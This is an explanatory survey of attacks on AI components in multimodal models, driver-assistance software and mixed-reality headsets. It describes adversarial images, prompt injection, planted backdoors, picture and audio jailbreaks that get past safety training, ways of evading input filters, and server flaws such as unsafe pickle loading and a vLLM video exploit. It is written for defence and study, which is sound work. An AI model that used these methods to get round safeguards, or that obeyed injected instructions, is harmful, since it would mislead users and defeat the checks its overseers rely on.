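# Security vulnerabilities of AI components in multimodal models, driver-assistance systems and mixed-reality headsets

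## How AI is built into these systems and where it can be attacked

Multimodal models, driver-assistance systems and mixed-reality devices all pass sensor data through a learned model and act on the result. A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as text with images or sound. A driver-assistance system is vehicle software that steers, brakes, accelerates or warns while a human remains responsible. A mixed-reality device is a headset or pair of glasses that senses the surroundings and adds images or sound to them. Each contains at least one AI component, meaning a learned model and the code that prepares its input, runs it and passes on its output.

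Programmers write the code, but a training process produces the model. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that the developer chooses an untrained network, a data set and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm then sets the parameters. The image-recognition network VGG-16 has about 135 million of them. Nobody can review that many numbers line by line as they would source code, so people mostly discover an attack on a model through its wrong behaviour, if at all.

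The attack surface, all the points where an attacker can influence a system, therefore includes more than the code. This is easiest to see by following one input through each kind of product.

### From an image to an answer

A vision-language model is a multimodal model that takes images and text and produces text. Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks what it shows. The file arrives compressed, so ordinary code first decodes it into a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and then resizes the grid to the dimensions the model requires. In a common design, a neural network called an image encoder divides the grid into small squares and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A smaller network then converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the question and the image vectors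 as one sequence and generates the answer piece by piece. The application displays the answer or passes it to another program.

An attack can succeed at the first of these steps, before the model has run. A software flaw is an ordinary programming or configuration error in the code or files around a model. For example, a decoder may calculate how much memory a picture needs from the dimensions declared in the file's header. If the header declares 40,000 by 40,000 pixels, at three bytes per pixel the picture needs 4.8 billion bytes. A 32-bit integer cannot hold a number above about 4.29 billion, so the result wraps round to roughly 505 million. The program reserves that much memory and then writes past the end of it while unpacking the picture. It may crash or run code chosen by the attacker. This error, called an integer overflow, is listed in CWE, the public catalogue of types of weakness,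 and can be fixed by checking the declared dimensions.

Nothing in that example depends on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that AI software inherits many of the weaknesses of other software, including its reliance on third-party code. The later steps add a new weakness, which *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes in a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles. Once image vectors and words share a sequence, a manipulated picture can disturb how the model handles text.

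### From a camera frame to the brakes

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai, turns camera images into driving commands. According to the developer's page *What is openpilot?*, it can steer, accelerate and brake automatically for other vehicles within its lane. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial reading of the code by kvynlim, describes a camera process that captures road frames 20 times a second and a model process that runs two networks on them, one for vision and one for driving policy. A planner then computes a trajectory, and a controller, running 100 times a second, computes steering and acceleration. Another process converts these into commands for the car's controller area network (CAN), through which the vehicle's computers exchange messages.

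DESOSA 2020's *from vision to architecture* (2020) describes a version of the chain that also used radar. One process combined the car's radar messages with the model's output and published values such as the distance to the car ahead, which the planner then used. A second sensor can expose a wrong camera reading only if the code that combines their data compares the two.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a simpler chain, which shows more clearly how an error in the model turns into late braking. An object detector draws a box around the vehicle ahead, and the software estimates the time to collision from the growth of that box over half a second. The width of a car in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the box grows from 100 to 110 pixels in half a second and the closing speed stays constant, the collision is 0.5 × 100/10 = 5 seconds away. If the detector draws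 the second box 5 pixels too narrow, at 105 pixels, the estimate doubles to 10 seconds. In the simulation's scoring, a frontal collision counts as preventable only if the need to brake arises at least v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that is 3.7 seconds, which leaves little room for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

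An attacker who can shift the box doesn't need to tamper with the brakes or the code. A model flaw is a weakness in what the model has learned, and attackers can exploit it even when every line of code is correct. In the standard example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier misclassified them. Vassilev and colleagues list this among the physically realisable attacks. The software decoded the image, ran the network and passed on the output as its programmers intended. With no faulty code to correct, the developer has to retrain the model, filter its inputs or check its outputs against another source.

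Limiting a system's output gives only partial protection. The small research vehicles in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) use a network that outputs two numbers, the coordinates of a point in the image to steer towards. A controller converts the horizontal coordinate into a steering angle, and the motor stage caps the commands and limits how fast they may change. These limits prevent a violent swerve, but the vehicle can still steer towards a wrong target if the commands stay within the permitted range.

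### From a scene to an overlay

The AI in a headset takes in speech, camera images, motion data and eye tracking. *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 95 papers on headsets and glasses that use language models, describes how these systems typically work. The device processes its sensor data, for instance by converting speech to text, and sends a query, often to a remote service. The query may contain text, images or a description of the virtual objects already in the scene. When the device receives the reply, it draws a label or an arrow over the surroundings, or speaks. Some systems call the model only when the user asks, while others call it in the background whenever a new object appears. Many chain several models, so a corrupted result at one stage becomes the input of the next.

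Developers usually build such applications in a game engine like Unity and add third-party packages. In current engines, these packages share access to the displayed scene, with little of the isolation that a web browser imposes on third-party content. A malicious package cannot call the application's private functions or stop its query to the model, but it can alter the virtual objects that the query describes. The application then sends the altered scene as if it were its own, and the headset displays the model's answer. Even a perfectly accurate model would not prevent this attack, because the query itself describes a falsified scene.

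This is an integration flaw, which means another component relies on a model's input or output without checking it. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated four attacks that exploit such unprotected context, across Meta Quest 3, Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, Android and Microsoft HoloLens 2. The same kind of flaw can affect a model's output. Language models in robots often produce structured text that a control module executes, and Xing and colleagues warn that an attacker who can influence that text can also influence how the robot moves.

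Each of these flaws can occur in more than one kind of product. Cars also decode images, for example, and headsets can also misclassify objects. An attack may also need more than one flaw, such as a model whose output can be changed by a sticker and a planner that acts on that output without checking it.

### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong output that the attacker wants. The usual formal definition limits the size of the alteration. Let f be the model and x an input, such as the list of all colour values in an image. The attacker looks for a change d that alters no input value by more than e and makes f(x + d) differ from f(x). The correct answer must stay the same, because otherwise the new output may not be an error. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this condition by comparing a classifier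 with a ground truth. When both are linear, an adversarial example exists if the input lies further from the true boundary between classes than from the classifier's boundary, since a change can then cross the classifier's boundary without crossing the true one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out why small changes can suffice in a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the products, so its score is w · x. After the change, the score is

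w · (x + d) = w · x + w · d.

To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds e to each input value with a positive weight and subtracts e from each one with a negative weight. Every change then raises the score, and the total increase is e × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of input values.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size for recognition networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.001 and each value can change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, about 3% of its range, the score can shift by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. If a logistic function converts the score into a probability, that shift can take the model from 9% to 91%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.001 in size, they typically shift the score by only about 0.012.

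The effect was large in practice too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic-regression model, which is linear in this sense, to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction that increased the error, although people could still read the digits. For deep networks, they computed the gradient, which gives the effect of each input value on the model's error, and used it to choose the direction in which to move each value by e. One network trained to classify small colour photographs then got 87% of them wrong.

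The 4.7 shows only how small changes add up. Deep networks are not linear, so it does not predict how any real vision model behaves. Researchers still disagree about why deep networks are so easily misled. Goodfellow and colleagues held that they behave too much like linear models, while Berghoff and colleagues point to non-linearity, through which a small change in input can produce a large change in output. Xing and colleagues give both explanations in the same survey. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers do not always have this problem, which counts against the linear explanation. It also reviews a rival explanation, in which models rely on features that help to separate the classes but that tiny changes can destroy.

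The limit e is convenient for digital experiments. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged, and there may be nobody looking at the image. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated goal, therefore means little unless we also know how large the change was, which model was attacked, and whether the test used a digital file or a real road.

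### Hidden instructions and planted behaviour

In a prompt injection attack, a language model treats content supplied as data as an instruction and follows it. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document or picture to be examined all reach the model in one stream. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation between instructions and data. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in material the model takes in while it works, such as a web page, and the user may never see it.

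A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays hidden until a trigger appears. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, a traffic-sign model classifies stop signs correctly until somebody puts a yellow sticky note on one, which the model then classifies as a speed limit of 100. Ordinary test images contain no sticky notes, so the model passes its tests. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must interfere with the model or its training beforehand, unlike with an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness that training left by accident.

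### What the attacker can reach

Whether a vulnerability matters for a given product depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and access.

Attacks through the physical surroundings require the least access. Anyone can put up a sign, print a pattern or play a sound where a sensor will pick it up, without a password. But the change has to work at different viewing angles and temperatures and with dirt on the lens, and Berghoff and colleagues say nobody can fully foresee or simulate such conditions. A result on image files is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a moving car.

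A malicious third-party library gives the attacker access to the application, but not full control of it. The headset attacks above assume this level of access. A developer must first install the library, which is a real obstacle, but developers already get 3D models and camera functions from Unity's stores and GitHub.

An attacker with supply-chain access acts even earlier, tampering with training data, a pre-trained model or a software framework that others then build on. Some publishers distribute a data set as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. They also report research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived further training by its new owner.

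In a white-box attack, the attacker is assumed to have full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. This assumption serves mainly to test the worst case, but it may be close to the truth for open-source products such as openpilot, whose code anyone can study. Keeping a model secret offers limited protection. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits inputs and observes outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build an adversarial example on it and use that example against the target, where it often still works. Berghoff and colleagues classify this substitute method as grey-box, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge, while Vassilev and colleagues list it as a black-box technique. Because the labels vary, comparing published success rates requires checking what knowledge and access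 the attacker had in each study.

### Flaws outside the AI component

Some flaws outside the AI components can let an attacker take over a driver-assistance function. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (September 2026) reported seven previously unknown flaws in the standards behind CAN XL, the newest version of the in-vehicle network. An attacker who already controls one computer on that network could intercept and replace messages, or take another computer offline. The researchers confirmed all seven flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a physical test set-up that imitates a vehicle's network. They did not show a way into the car from outside.

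An attacker who changes or blocks a message could stop the car from braking, just as a model flaw could, even if the camera model has detected the obstacle and the planner has issued the right command. The seven flaws are in the rules for sending messages and handling errors, so a vehicle with no learned model would have them too, and retraining a model would fix none of them. Georgia Tech's researchers propose changes to the standard, along with message authentication and systems that detect unusual traffic. CAN XL is not yet widely used in production vehicles, and one manufacturer of the tested devices has already released a fix.

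## How images and sounds mislead multimodal models

A phone photograph measuring 4,000 by 3,000 has 12 million pixels. An image encoder that accepts 224 by 224 takes about 50,000, so software first shrinks the photograph to about 1/240 as many pixels. ViT-B/16, a widely used public encoder, then cuts the smaller image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. That gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values.

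The encoder mixes information between patches as it turns them into vectors, so the vector for a patch of fur also reflects the ear next to it. It also produces a summary vector for the whole picture. Many vision-language models use an encoder from the CLIP family, which developers train on captioned pictures until each picture and its caption have similar vectors. The projection network, a smaller network between the encoder and the language model, then changes the length of the patch vectors, for example from 768 numbers to 4,096.

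A short question might add a dozen vectors to the 196 from the picture. The language model computes each word of its answer from this whole sequence through attention, which sets how strongly each entry influences the others. Nothing in that calculation prevents an image vector from acting as an instruction. Developers put markers around the picture and train the model to favour instructions from the developer and the user, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the picture but doesn't rule it out. The model can't ignore all words in pictures, because people ask it to read menus, forms and screenshots.

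Models process sound in a similar way. In a common design, software cuts a recording into short slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. An audio encoder turns the resulting grid into vectors, which join the text in one sequence. Other products transcribe speech first and pass only the words to the language model. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that developers often train encoders on one kind of input before joining them to a language model, so the combined system inherits the encoder's weaknesses. Of the 65 studies they catalogue in detail, 58 involve images or video and only nine involve audio, so there is much less evidence on sound.

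### Pixel changes that imitate another picture

The most direct attack adjusts the pixels of one picture until its vectors resemble those of another. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek on a Trip*, tried this on Janus-Pro, an openly published vision-language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had full access to the encoder. For an original picture and a target picture, they averaged the patch vectors of each, then changed the original's pixels step by step to reduce

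‖average(altered) − average(target)‖²,

the squared distance between the two averages. They stopped when the averages were close and pointed in nearly the same direction, within about 18 degrees, or after 10,000 steps.

The goal was a targeted hallucination, in which the model describes things from the target picture that a person can't see in the altered one. The researchers tested 200 pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using general questions such as what the picture shows. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classed 98% of the answers about altered pictures as hallucinations, against 1% for the originals. The altered pictures scored 0.88 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Larger steps lowered the similarity to 0.72 and raised the hallucination rate by only one percentage point.

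The jump from 1% to 98% somewhat overstates the attack's effect. The judge marked an answer about an altered picture wrong if it contained any element of the target, but marked an answer about an original wrong only if it contradicted the reference answer. The word-overlap results are more mixed. Overlap with the correct description fell from 0.43 to 0.17, while overlap with the target's description rose from 0.07 to 0.17. For example, when a picture of a cake shaped like a roast turkey was altered to be read as cows in a field, Janus-Pro described it as cows on a plate.

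An attacker without access to the target's encoder can use the substitute method described earlier. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five public models to attack commercial ones. They let each colour value change by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps, twice the limit in the earlier linear example. In each of 300 rounds, they compared the summary vectors of the altered and target pictures and matched ten groups of similar patches, giving less weight to groups without a good match. They repeated the comparison on copies with different brightness and colour balance so that the change wouldn't depend on the quirks of one encoder.

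These additions make the attack much more effective. In a test on 100 picture pairs, the average success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without the brightness and colour copies, and to 69.2% without the patch groups.

In August 2026 the same researchers tested 1,000 pairs on five recent commercial models, asking each for a description of at most 25 words. They counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o rated the description at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to the same model's description of the target picture. The attack succeeded in 61.4% of trials on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Chance agreement can't explain these rates, since one older method averaged 0.1% on six slightly earlier commercial models under the same scoring.

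Newer versions of the models offered little protection. On the same pairs, the attack's success rate fell from 69.6% for GPT-5.5 to 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% for Claude Opus 5. It rose from 77.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The choice of attack mattered more, as the best earlier method succeeded only 32.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

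An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), an earlier untargeted method succeeded in 64.3% of trials on GPT-4o and 63.7% on the much newer GPT-5.4.

This causes harm when a person or system relies on the model's description, even though the model isn't following a command. For instance, a moderation service that screens uploads with a vision-language model could approve a forbidden picture because the model described it as a harmless one.

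Researchers attacked speech systems in the same way long before multimodal chatbots existed. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Carlini and Wagner, who had full access to a speech recogniser, adjusted a recording until the system transcribed it as a phrase they had chosen. Others later hid such changes beneath louder sounds, where people don't notice them.

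### Readable text in the picture

Writing words into a picture takes no optimisation and no knowledge of the model. The attacker may be a user attempting a jailbreak, which means getting the model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, or a third party using the picture for indirect prompt injection against somebody else's model.

An early jailbreak called FigStep puts a harmful request into a picture as an unfinished list and asks the model to complete the list. It succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on six older open models. Results on later models are less uniform. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) submitted 1,000 jailbreak prompts to four models, both as text and as black letters on a white 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, using twelve font sizes. GPT-4o judged whether the models had complied.

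| Model | Prompt as text | Prompt as picture, best font size | Prompt as picture, 6-pixel font |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

For two of the four models, moving the prompt into a picture made the attack much weaker. Part of the reason is that about a quarter of the prompts contained strings of odd characters that an algorithm had optimised to work as text. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as pictures, which accounts for more than half of that model's overall gap between text and pictures. On Qwen3-VL, the same prompts worked equally well in both forms.

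Attack success also depends on how legible the text is. It rose steeply as text size increased from 6 to about 10 pixels, then levelled off. Heavy blur cut the success rate against Claude from 18.0% to 0.7%. Turning the picture by 30 degrees halved the rate against Mistral but did not change it for GPT-4o. The drawback of using blur as a defence is that it also destroys text that users want the model to read.

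The researchers switched off the provider's separate content filters for the three commercial models, so the experiment's rates describe the models rather than the finished products. They also told each model to follow the instructions in the picture. The results therefore measure how well a model refuses harmful requests from its own user, not how often it would obey a stranger's instructions when the user had asked for something else, such as a summary of a web page.

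### Pictures that change when software resizes them

An attacker can use the shrinking step to hide such text from people. Suppose software reduces a picture from 4,480 by 4,480 pixels to 224 by 224, so that each pixel of the small picture replaces a 20-by-20 block. The simplest resizing method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 399. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can set them to form a second picture. These pixels make up 0.25% of the full-size image, where they look like faint scattered dots, but they make up all of the resized image.

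A common alternative, bilinear interpolation, blends the four nearest pixels. Unless the software smooths the picture first, the other 396 pixels in the 400-pixel block still have no effect. Averaging the whole block removes most of the attacker's opportunity, because changing one pixel from black to white then shifts the result by only 255/400, or about 0.6 of a brightness step.

The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, but nothing about the model's parameters. After resizing, the model receives an ordinary picture of words, so the attack can't work better than readable text does. The text must also be legible at the reduced size. A person who checks the full-size picture before uploading it sees nothing wrong, which is the attacker's advantage. An application can reveal the hidden text to the user by displaying the reduced version that the model receives.

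### Safeguards that cover text better than pictures and sound

Developers have done much of their safety training with text. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (October 2025) claimed that this leaves a very large gap. They reported that harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time in text, but more than 75% of the time after simple changes to a picture or recording.

The researchers tested four models with pictures (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o) and three with sound (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o). Of their 1,900 prompts, 190 were text, 570 were pictures and 1,140 were recordings. The prompts covered general harmful content, the sexual exploitation of children, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and the researchers report no human check of its verdicts.

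The strongest image attack, which split the key words of a request across several small images, reached a success rate of 89% for CBRN requests to the Llama 4 models. For the audio attacks, the researchers used a speech generator to read the requests aloud, then added an echo or changed the pitch, speed or volume. Plain speech succeeded in 25% of CBRN requests to the audio version of GPT-4o and 19% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an echo, the rate reached 74% on GPT-4o's audio version and 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker needs only an account and basic editing software.

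The headline contrast between 0% for text and 75% for audio is weaker than it looks, because the text baseline came from the four picture models and the audio models had none of their own. The researchers also left out types of sample that had shown little effect on the models under test, which raises the rates. Some rates come from few prompts. The 63.3% for sped-up recordings about child exploitation on Gemini 2.5 Pro is 19 of 30 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 78%. The researchers state that the best attacks exceed 70% on CBRN requests "across all models", but they report peaks of 17% to 24% for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V.

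The judge also counted an attack as successful when the model gave instructions with a warning, which happened in 155 of the 305 successful attacks on Llama 4 Scout. The model still failed to refuse in those cases, but the verdict doesn't establish that the instructions were correct or useful.

The comparison for Llama 4 is sounder, since the same models rarely complied with the text versions. The gap is therefore real for some models, but it clearly isn't universal, because pictures worked much less well than text on GPT-4o and Claude in the test by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Besides testing different models, the two studies presented requests differently. Kumar's team rearranged the request when moving it into the picture, while Balakrishnan's rendered it as a page of text. Neither design shows how much of the difference comes from the prompts, the layout or the model.

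### Whether jailbreak images transfer

An attacker can also use an optimised picture as a jailbreak, adjusting its pixels until the model gives harmful answers to a range of requests. If such a picture worked on every model, anyone could build it on an open model and use it against commercial products.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models to test whether an image optimised to jailbreak one model would also jailbreak others. The images always worked on the model they were optimised against, usually within 500 steps. They had little or no effect on other models, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

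Attacks developed on one model worked on another only when the two were closely related. When models started from identical parameters and were trained on overlapping data, the harmfulness score of the answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked directly. Developing the attack on eight closely related models together brought the score on a ninth, unseen model near its maximum. One related model, whose developers had first trained the projection network in a separate stage, resisted even this attack.

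That exception may help explain why false descriptions transfer so much better than jailbreaks. To change a description, the attacker mainly has to shift the encoder's output, and encoders trained on similar pictures produce related vectors. A jailbreak also depends on how the projection network and the language model respond to those vectors, and these differ between models. Schaeffer's team said they had no clear explanation for the difference in transfer.

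In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks tied each picture to one model by rewarding one exact sequence of words. Their own method rewards any output with a similar meaning. During optimisation they also moved, rotated and scaled the picture at random and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours robust shapes over fine noise. They report that pictures built on a single open model beat earlier optimised jailbreaks on models that weren't used to build them. The commercial models they targeted were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

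In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took two pictures that jailbreak the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and optimised a curved path of intermediate pictures between them. All 21 pictures sampled along the curve also jailbroke the model, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line. Blocking a known jailbreak picture is therefore of little use, because an attacker can generate many others along such a curve. Their attack's success rate was 24.69 percentage points higher than FigStep's against GPT-5.6 and 27.34 points higher against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

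This doesn't overturn the negative finding, because the method requires data that Schaeffer's attacker didn't have. To attack a further model, it trains two small classifiers on that model's behaviour, one to predict whether the model will refuse a picture and one to predict whether its answer will be harmful. The attacker therefore needs a collection of jailbreak pictures and the target's responses to them. On current evidence, an attacker doesn't need to query commercial models to build a picture that many of them will misdescribe, but still seems to need feedback from a frontier model to build a picture that jailbreaks it.

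### Defences and adaptive attackers

The simplest defence is to filter the picture before the model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested six filters on six commercial models, with 100 picture pairs per model. Without a filter, their attack succeeded in 85.5% of trials. The success rate fell to 80.3% with JPEG compression, 77.8% with fewer brightness levels, and 60.5% with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The most effective of the six, a learned filter called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%.

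Even that probably overstates how well the defence works. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and can design around it, but the researchers don't describe adapting their attack to the filters. They gained 18 percentage points by optimising over copies with altered brightness and colour, and an attacker could adapt by adding filtered copies in the same way.

An older attack, FigStep, succeeded in 36% of attempts on GPT-4V, OpenAI's early vision model. The rate rose to 70% after FigStep's designers changed the layout of the picture to get past a detector that read text in images, according to Kumar and colleagues. Attackers could also adapt to the defence that Kumar and colleagues propose, which transcribes each picture or recording and compares the model's response to the transcript with its response to the original. Kumar and colleagues left measurements of this and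 their other defences to future work.

Another proposal is to include altered pictures and recordings in safety training. Kumar's team warn that a model trained this way may start to refuse harmless inputs that resemble attacks, and that no training set can cover every possible alteration. A fair test would have to measure both how often the model refuses ordinary requests and how often new attacks succeed.

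Randomised smoothing, which Islam and colleagues suggest for future work, offers something that adaptation can't defeat, namely a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the majority result. If the noise has standard deviation s and the winning label would receive at least a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

s × Φ⁻¹(p)

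can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The guarantee covers much smaller changes than those made by the attacks described above. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, it covers changes of length up to 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A change of 16/255 in all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture has length √150,528 × 16/255, or about 24, which is more than 40 times that limit. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the picture harder to classify. The formula also assumes a fixed list of labels, so a developer would have to adapt it to cover a model that answers in free text.

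## Flaws in model files and the software that runs models

A flaw in a model's files or in the surrounding software can give an attacker control of the computer that runs the model, whereas a picture that misleads the model does not compromise the computer.

A company that wants to run an open vision-language model first downloads it, often from a public repository such as Hugging Face. The download contains the model's parameters (weights) and a configuration file that describes its layers. It may also contain Python code for parts of the network that standard libraries don't cover. A loader then rebuilds the network in memory and fills in the weights. An inference server accepts requests, decodes any pictures or video in them, runs the model and returns the output.

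### Why loading a model can run code

Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, a format that can store almost any Python object. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of those instructions call a function named in the file, with arguments also taken from the file. Ordinary model files use these calls to create arrays of numbers, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. The command runs while the file loads, and the model may work perfectly afterwards.

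*CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a vulnerability in Transformers4Rec, an NVIDIA library for recommendation models. The library used pickle to load checkpoints (saved states of a model), so a malicious checkpoint could run code with root privileges, which give full control of the machine. CVE-2025-23298 is the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities.

Safer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and a description of them. Safetensors has no instruction for calling a function. A short header lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and the rest is raw data. The loader checks the header and copies the data into memory. For example, an array of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can reject a header that gives any other size.

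A file that stores only numbers still has to be parsed, and a carelessly written parser can contain memory errors like the integer overflow described earlier. The format also doesn't protect a user who lets the loader run Python code that came with the download. If pickle files are still in use, a loader can allow only a short list of functions, which is safer as long as every function on the list is harmless.

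### CVE-2026-22778: from a video to control of the server

vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server. In February 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the server by sending it a video. The official advisory, available as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10.

The faulty code was a memory error in the JPEG 2000 decoder of FFmpeg, a collection of media decoders, rather than in vLLM itself. When a request contained the web address of a video, vLLM downloaded the file and passed it to OpenCV, an image and video library, which passed it to a bundled copy of FFmpeg.

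Video formats often store brightness at full resolution and colour at half the width and height, because people see less detail in colour. At one byte per value, a frame of W by H pixels needs W × H bytes for brightness but only a quarter of that for each colour channel. A JPEG 2000 file can reassign its channels, and the decoder accepted the reassignment without checking the sizes. It could therefore write the brightness data into memory reserved for a colour channel. The excess is

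W × H − (W × H)/4 = 0.75 × W × H bytes.

With a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the program writes 750,000 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved memory. The neighbouring memory may hold the address of a function that the program will call later. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the program run different code.

To choose a useful replacement, the attacker has to know where the program's code is in memory. Operating systems place it at random positions to make this hard, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. A second fault revealed a memory address to the sender of a request. When the request contained a broken image, vLLM returned an error message from the Pillow image library (PIL) that included the address. According to the advisory, this reduced the possible positions from about 4 billion to about eight.

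The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. The advisory lists deployments that don't serve a video model as unaffected, so many multimodal servers were not open to the full attack. Servers with a video model were badly exposed because a default installation required no password, and even when one was configured, one route processed the video before checking the password. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), dated 3 February 2026, lists no known exploitation but classes the attack as automatable. The assessment was made one day after disclosure, so it doesn't show whether attackers used the flaw later.

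### An incomplete repair

Version 0.14.1 removed memory addresses from error messages. *CVE-2026-22778*, by the security company Miggo, says the developers addressed the overflow by upgrading the OpenCV package to one with a patched copy of FFmpeg. Updating FFmpeg elsewhere on the server doesn't repair the bundled copy, so administrators have to check the one inside the installed package.

Companies that build vLLM into their own products also have to distribute the fix. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Red Hat added version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server to the list of affected products on 29 June 2026, almost five months after disclosure.

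The fix to the error messages missed several routes. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), on 9 January the developers added the function that removes addresses. Six days later they added an interface, compatible with Anthropic's, that returned error messages without calling that function. Two more additions, in March and May, repeated the mistake. vLLM's central error handler would have cleaned the messages, but the new routes handled their own errors, so it never received them.

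An attacker could therefore obtain a memory address by sending a broken image through the newer interface. The leak alone doesn't let an attacker run code, and the advisory rates its severity at only 5.3, but it would again make another memory error easier to exploit. NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail* lists version 0.23.1rc0 as the fix. The researcher who reported the leak also proposed cleaning every outgoing error in one place, so that programmers wouldn't have to remember to do it for each new route.

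vLLM's developers have made the same kind of mistake with incoming media. Their central media loader restricts which web addresses and local files a request may name. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, the code for one multimodal model, MiMo-V2-Omni, fetched images and audio itself and bypassed those restrictions. A user could make the server read local files or contact addresses on the company's internal network. Another flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026), needed no malformed data at all. The video loader set no limit on the number of frames, so a single request could exhaust the server's memory.

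### ShadowMQ: one unsafe function in several servers

Pickle caused a similar problem in the messages that inference servers exchange. A large model often runs across several processes or machines, which pass work to each other through a messaging library such as ZeroMQ. ZeroMQ's Python version includes a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. Unless the software checks who sent the message, anyone who can reach the port can run code on the receiving machine.

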